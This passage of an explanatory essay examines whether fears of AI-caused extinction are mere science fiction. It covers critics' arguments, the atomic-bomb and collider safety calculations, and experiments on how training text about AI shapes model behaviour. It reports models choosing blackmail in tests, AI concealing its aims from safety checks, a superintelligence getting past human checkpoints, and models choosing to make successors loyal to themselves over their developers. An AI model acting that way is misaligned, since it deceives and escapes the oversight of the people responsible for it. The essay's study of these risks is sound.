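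The idea's appearance in science fiction doesn't make it true or false. Science fiction has described things that later happened, such as Jules Verne's trip to the Moon a century before Apollo, and things that haven't, such as H. G. Wells's time machine.

Fiction can still distort people's sense of which dangers are likely. Yudkowsky warned about this in a 2007 essay on what he called generalizing from fictional evidence. People who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* treat its events almost as if they had happened, though the film's writers chose them to make a good story. Even those who think the plot is silly may start from it and ask only how the real future will differ.

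Fiction can also make people too optimistic. Films about killer robots usually give the heroes a chance. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, without a warning or a fight, because this would be dull to watch.

Yudkowsky's warning applies to his own story about Sable, and to every other scenario that people remember because it is vivid. One expert in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's book and a similar one by the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories". The expert added that these stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

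### Missing steps

Greg Notch of Expel objected to the reasoning behind Amodei's warning about an internet takeover. He told Sabin that you can invent endless science fiction plots if you don't have to "show your predicates", meaning the assumptions that lead from an idea to reality. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne was harsher, saying in an Associated Press story that doomsday arguments in general "don't really hold water" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking".

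Notch's demand is reasonable, and Amodei's few sentences didn't meet it, but other writers have stated their assumptions. Carlsmith listed six premises and gave each a probability, so anyone who rejects his conclusion can say which premise is wrong instead of calling the argument childish.

Some critics do examine the steps. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that any path to extinction has points where people could intervene. AI still needs people to keep it running, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive unless the economy were fully automated. People would see that coming because someone would have to build such an economy. A superintelligence could kill large numbers of people only if it controlled suitable weapons, and governments could refuse to give it any.

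Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, agree that checkpoints exist but doubt that those that come after the creation of a superintelligence would be much use, because it might get past them. Checkpoints also work only if people are willing to stop at them. A fully automated economy would be a warning sign, but companies would have strong commercial reasons to build one anyway.

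### Can anyone prove it wrong?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They concluded that people can judge how plausible such futures are but can't prove or disprove them. They found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that AI would become dangerous when it became conscious, and one predicted that it would develop motives once it knew it could die.

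They also repeat the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" reasoning, in which a writer begins by asking what would happen if superintelligence appeared and soon demands action as though its arrival were certain.

These are good criticisms of careless papers. But the best-known scenarios don't require consciousness. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could be dangerous without feeling anything. Bareis and colleagues did their search for papers in September 2024, before *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out.

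Critics who call AI extinction science fiction are right that nobody can test the prediction in the usual way. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to confirm it. If it hasn't done so by 2050, a believer who never gave a deadline can say it is still coming. However, the claim that AI will never cause extinction is just as hard to prove.

Many of the steps are testable. If no model had ever chosen blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, the case for instrumental convergence would be weaker. If METR had found that AI wasn't speeding up research at Anthropic, *AI 2027* would look much less plausible. A scenario should be called unfalsifiable only if its author would accept no result at any step as evidence against it.

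### Who gains from the warnings?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday benefits technology companies. In an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, they say the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. They add that this image lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Guerrero-Saade thinks doomsday arguments help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people.

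Swoboda and colleagues tested each part of this charge. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements kept employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be hard to explain if the company wanted to publicize those risks.

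Swoboda's team isn't neutral either, because one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. But a motive is only a reason to check someone's evidence, since people can benefit from the fear of a danger that is real.

The warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Statement on AI Risk's words about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The Party has no obvious reason to help American companies raise money, so the essay is evidence that the fear is not only marketing.

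Such endorsements are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Politicians and editors mostly rely on arguments that researchers have already made, so their agreement adds little. They also have their own interests. China's government, for example, might welcome limits on a technology in which American companies are ahead. Even endorsements from leading scientists can't settle the matter, because other leading scientists disagree. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton's and LeCun's assessments are so far apart that at least one must be fundamentally wrong.

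### Does talk of doom distract from present harm?

Richards and colleagues worry most that surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers will get less attention if extinction becomes a global priority. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to look where others are looking. Richards and colleagues would continue some research on extinction, but would not rank it with pandemics and nuclear war.

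*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to sound like the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, the participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would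 be.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group in the third experiment considered these harms more likely than an existential catastrophe.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjusting for the large number of comparisons. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

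Hoes seemed to have no sympathy for the doomsday view. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, she called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, not how governments spend money or what newspapers choose to cover over several years. Swoboda and colleagues give a political example from California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

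Some policies that reduce one danger can worsen another, so even people who care about both have to choose. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, which might keep a dangerous system from spreading but also make it harder to examine companies' models or prevent monopolies.

Talk of extinction may also be too ineffective to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that it had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation reached a mass audience, and it is too early to know whether the interest it drew will last.

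### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Serious scientists have investigated dangers that sounded like science fiction. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. He took his concern to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the American bomb project (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, thought such a reaction would be "the ultimate catastrophe", and that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

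At extremely high temperatures, atomic nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and some of these reactions release energy. The fear was that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, heating the air around them until its nitrogen fused too, and that the reaction could spread across the whole planet.

Bethe and his colleagues became convinced that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The best-known calculation is in a secret report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946. It may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly.

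The three physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. A reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. They calculated the gain from collisions between nitrogen nuclei, because the other common nuclei in air are much more stable. They didn't know how often such collisions caused a reaction, so they assumed one occurred every time two nuclei touched. They also assumed each reaction released as much energy as it plausibly could.

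Very hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists found that this loss was greater than the gain at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. At around 100 billion degrees, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain.

No bomb of the time could heat enough air to near that temperature. On the report's assumptions, a bomb would have had to use up more than 1,000 tons of uranium or plutonium to do so, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In such a large fireball, light would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry away even more energy.

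The physicists therefore thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, even though they had deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They still recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a spreading explosion in either the air or the oceans. They calculated that the oceans could burn only if the water contained about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Even then, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

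### When the argument itself may be wrong

Nuclear physicists have also made serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It was 15 megatons, because they had ignored the contribution of one kind of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to show that experts can get a calculation badly wrong even when they understand the science and know that lives are at stake. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. To find the real probability, a reader must also allow for the chance that it is not:

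*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. The vertical line means "given that".

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

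A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper received the same scrutiny as those in the best journals.

The formula applies to any unlikely disaster with very high stakes. Ord and colleagues' test case is particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, estimated the risk from such matter to be below two in a billion per year. But the estimate depended on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to measure.

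The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural particle collisions for billions of years. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone considering the evidence would be on a planet that had survived by luck. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this problem after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and still found the collider safe, putting the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

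In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) gives the contrasting example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals on the shuttle's rockets. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

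A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. Independent arguments can also make the remaining doubt much smaller. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped charged black holes made by natural collisions, yet it has come to no harm. If this argument was also wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

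The formula matters most for extreme estimates. In his review of Carlsmith's argument, Thorstad put the risk at about one in five million. A reader who is 99% sure that Thorstad's reasoning is right, but would accept Carlsmith's 5% if it were wrong, should put the risk at about 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's estimate. Doubting an argument also lowers very high estimates. A reader who is 90% sure of Yudkowsky's argument for a 95% risk, and would otherwise accept 5%, should put the risk at 86%.

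### Where AI is different

As with the bomb and the colliders, people who fear AI have described how it could cause a disaster, and the disaster would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, those who want to dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than those who want to investigate it.

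Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right, but the surveys show that these estimates are also unreliable. His principle is a good reason to study the danger, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular burdensome policy.

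The biggest difference is that no settled theory lets anyone calculate a limit on the danger from AI. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew what air was made of and how hot electrons lose energy. Nobody can list the goals that training might produce, or calculate whether people would notice them in time. There is also no precedent for people living alongside a superintelligence, as there is for particle collisions, which have occurred in nature for billions of years.

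The physicists could exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still find that the atmosphere was safe. But when Carlsmith used the highest values he found plausible, he got a risk of about 40%. Nobody has produced a reassurance about AI as convincing as the bomb calculation, so that calculation is no reason to expect that fears about AI will also turn out to be groundless.

AI has one advantage over the bomb test. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory of rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones it predicts, and AI developers can do this as their systems improve. But a system that hid its aims would make the safety record look better than it was.

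### Stories of rebellion in the training data

Fiction might also contribute to the danger if models imitate the rebellious AI systems in their training text, as Amodei fears. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training text about AI changes how models behave.

They compared four small models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction passages. One model's documents showed AI behaving badly, and the other's showed it behaving well. These documents made up only about 1% of the training text.

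The researchers then gave each model situations with two possible actions. In one, taken from the story of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, they asked whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself.

| Training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% |

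These results cover questions on the same subjects as the added documents. On other questions, the stories of good behavior still cut harmful choices from 40% to 6%, but the stories of bad behavior made no difference. After further training to make the models useful assistants, the model trained on the good stories still did much better than the ordinary one. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behavior it had already learned was easier to correct.

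Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and these models were far weaker than the leading ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a follow-up that trained a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, on the same documents and then trained it to reason. The stories still slightly affected the model's answers to Tice's questions. In more realistic tests, including some where the model worked as an agent, good and bad stories made no consistent difference.

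Stories about AI can affect how a model behaves, but there is little evidence that they would make an advanced agent rebel. The experiments also give writers no good reason to stop describing disasters. In Tice and colleagues' tests, removing text about AI helped much less than adding stories in which an AI behaves well, and in many of those stories the AI considers the harmful choice before rejecting it.
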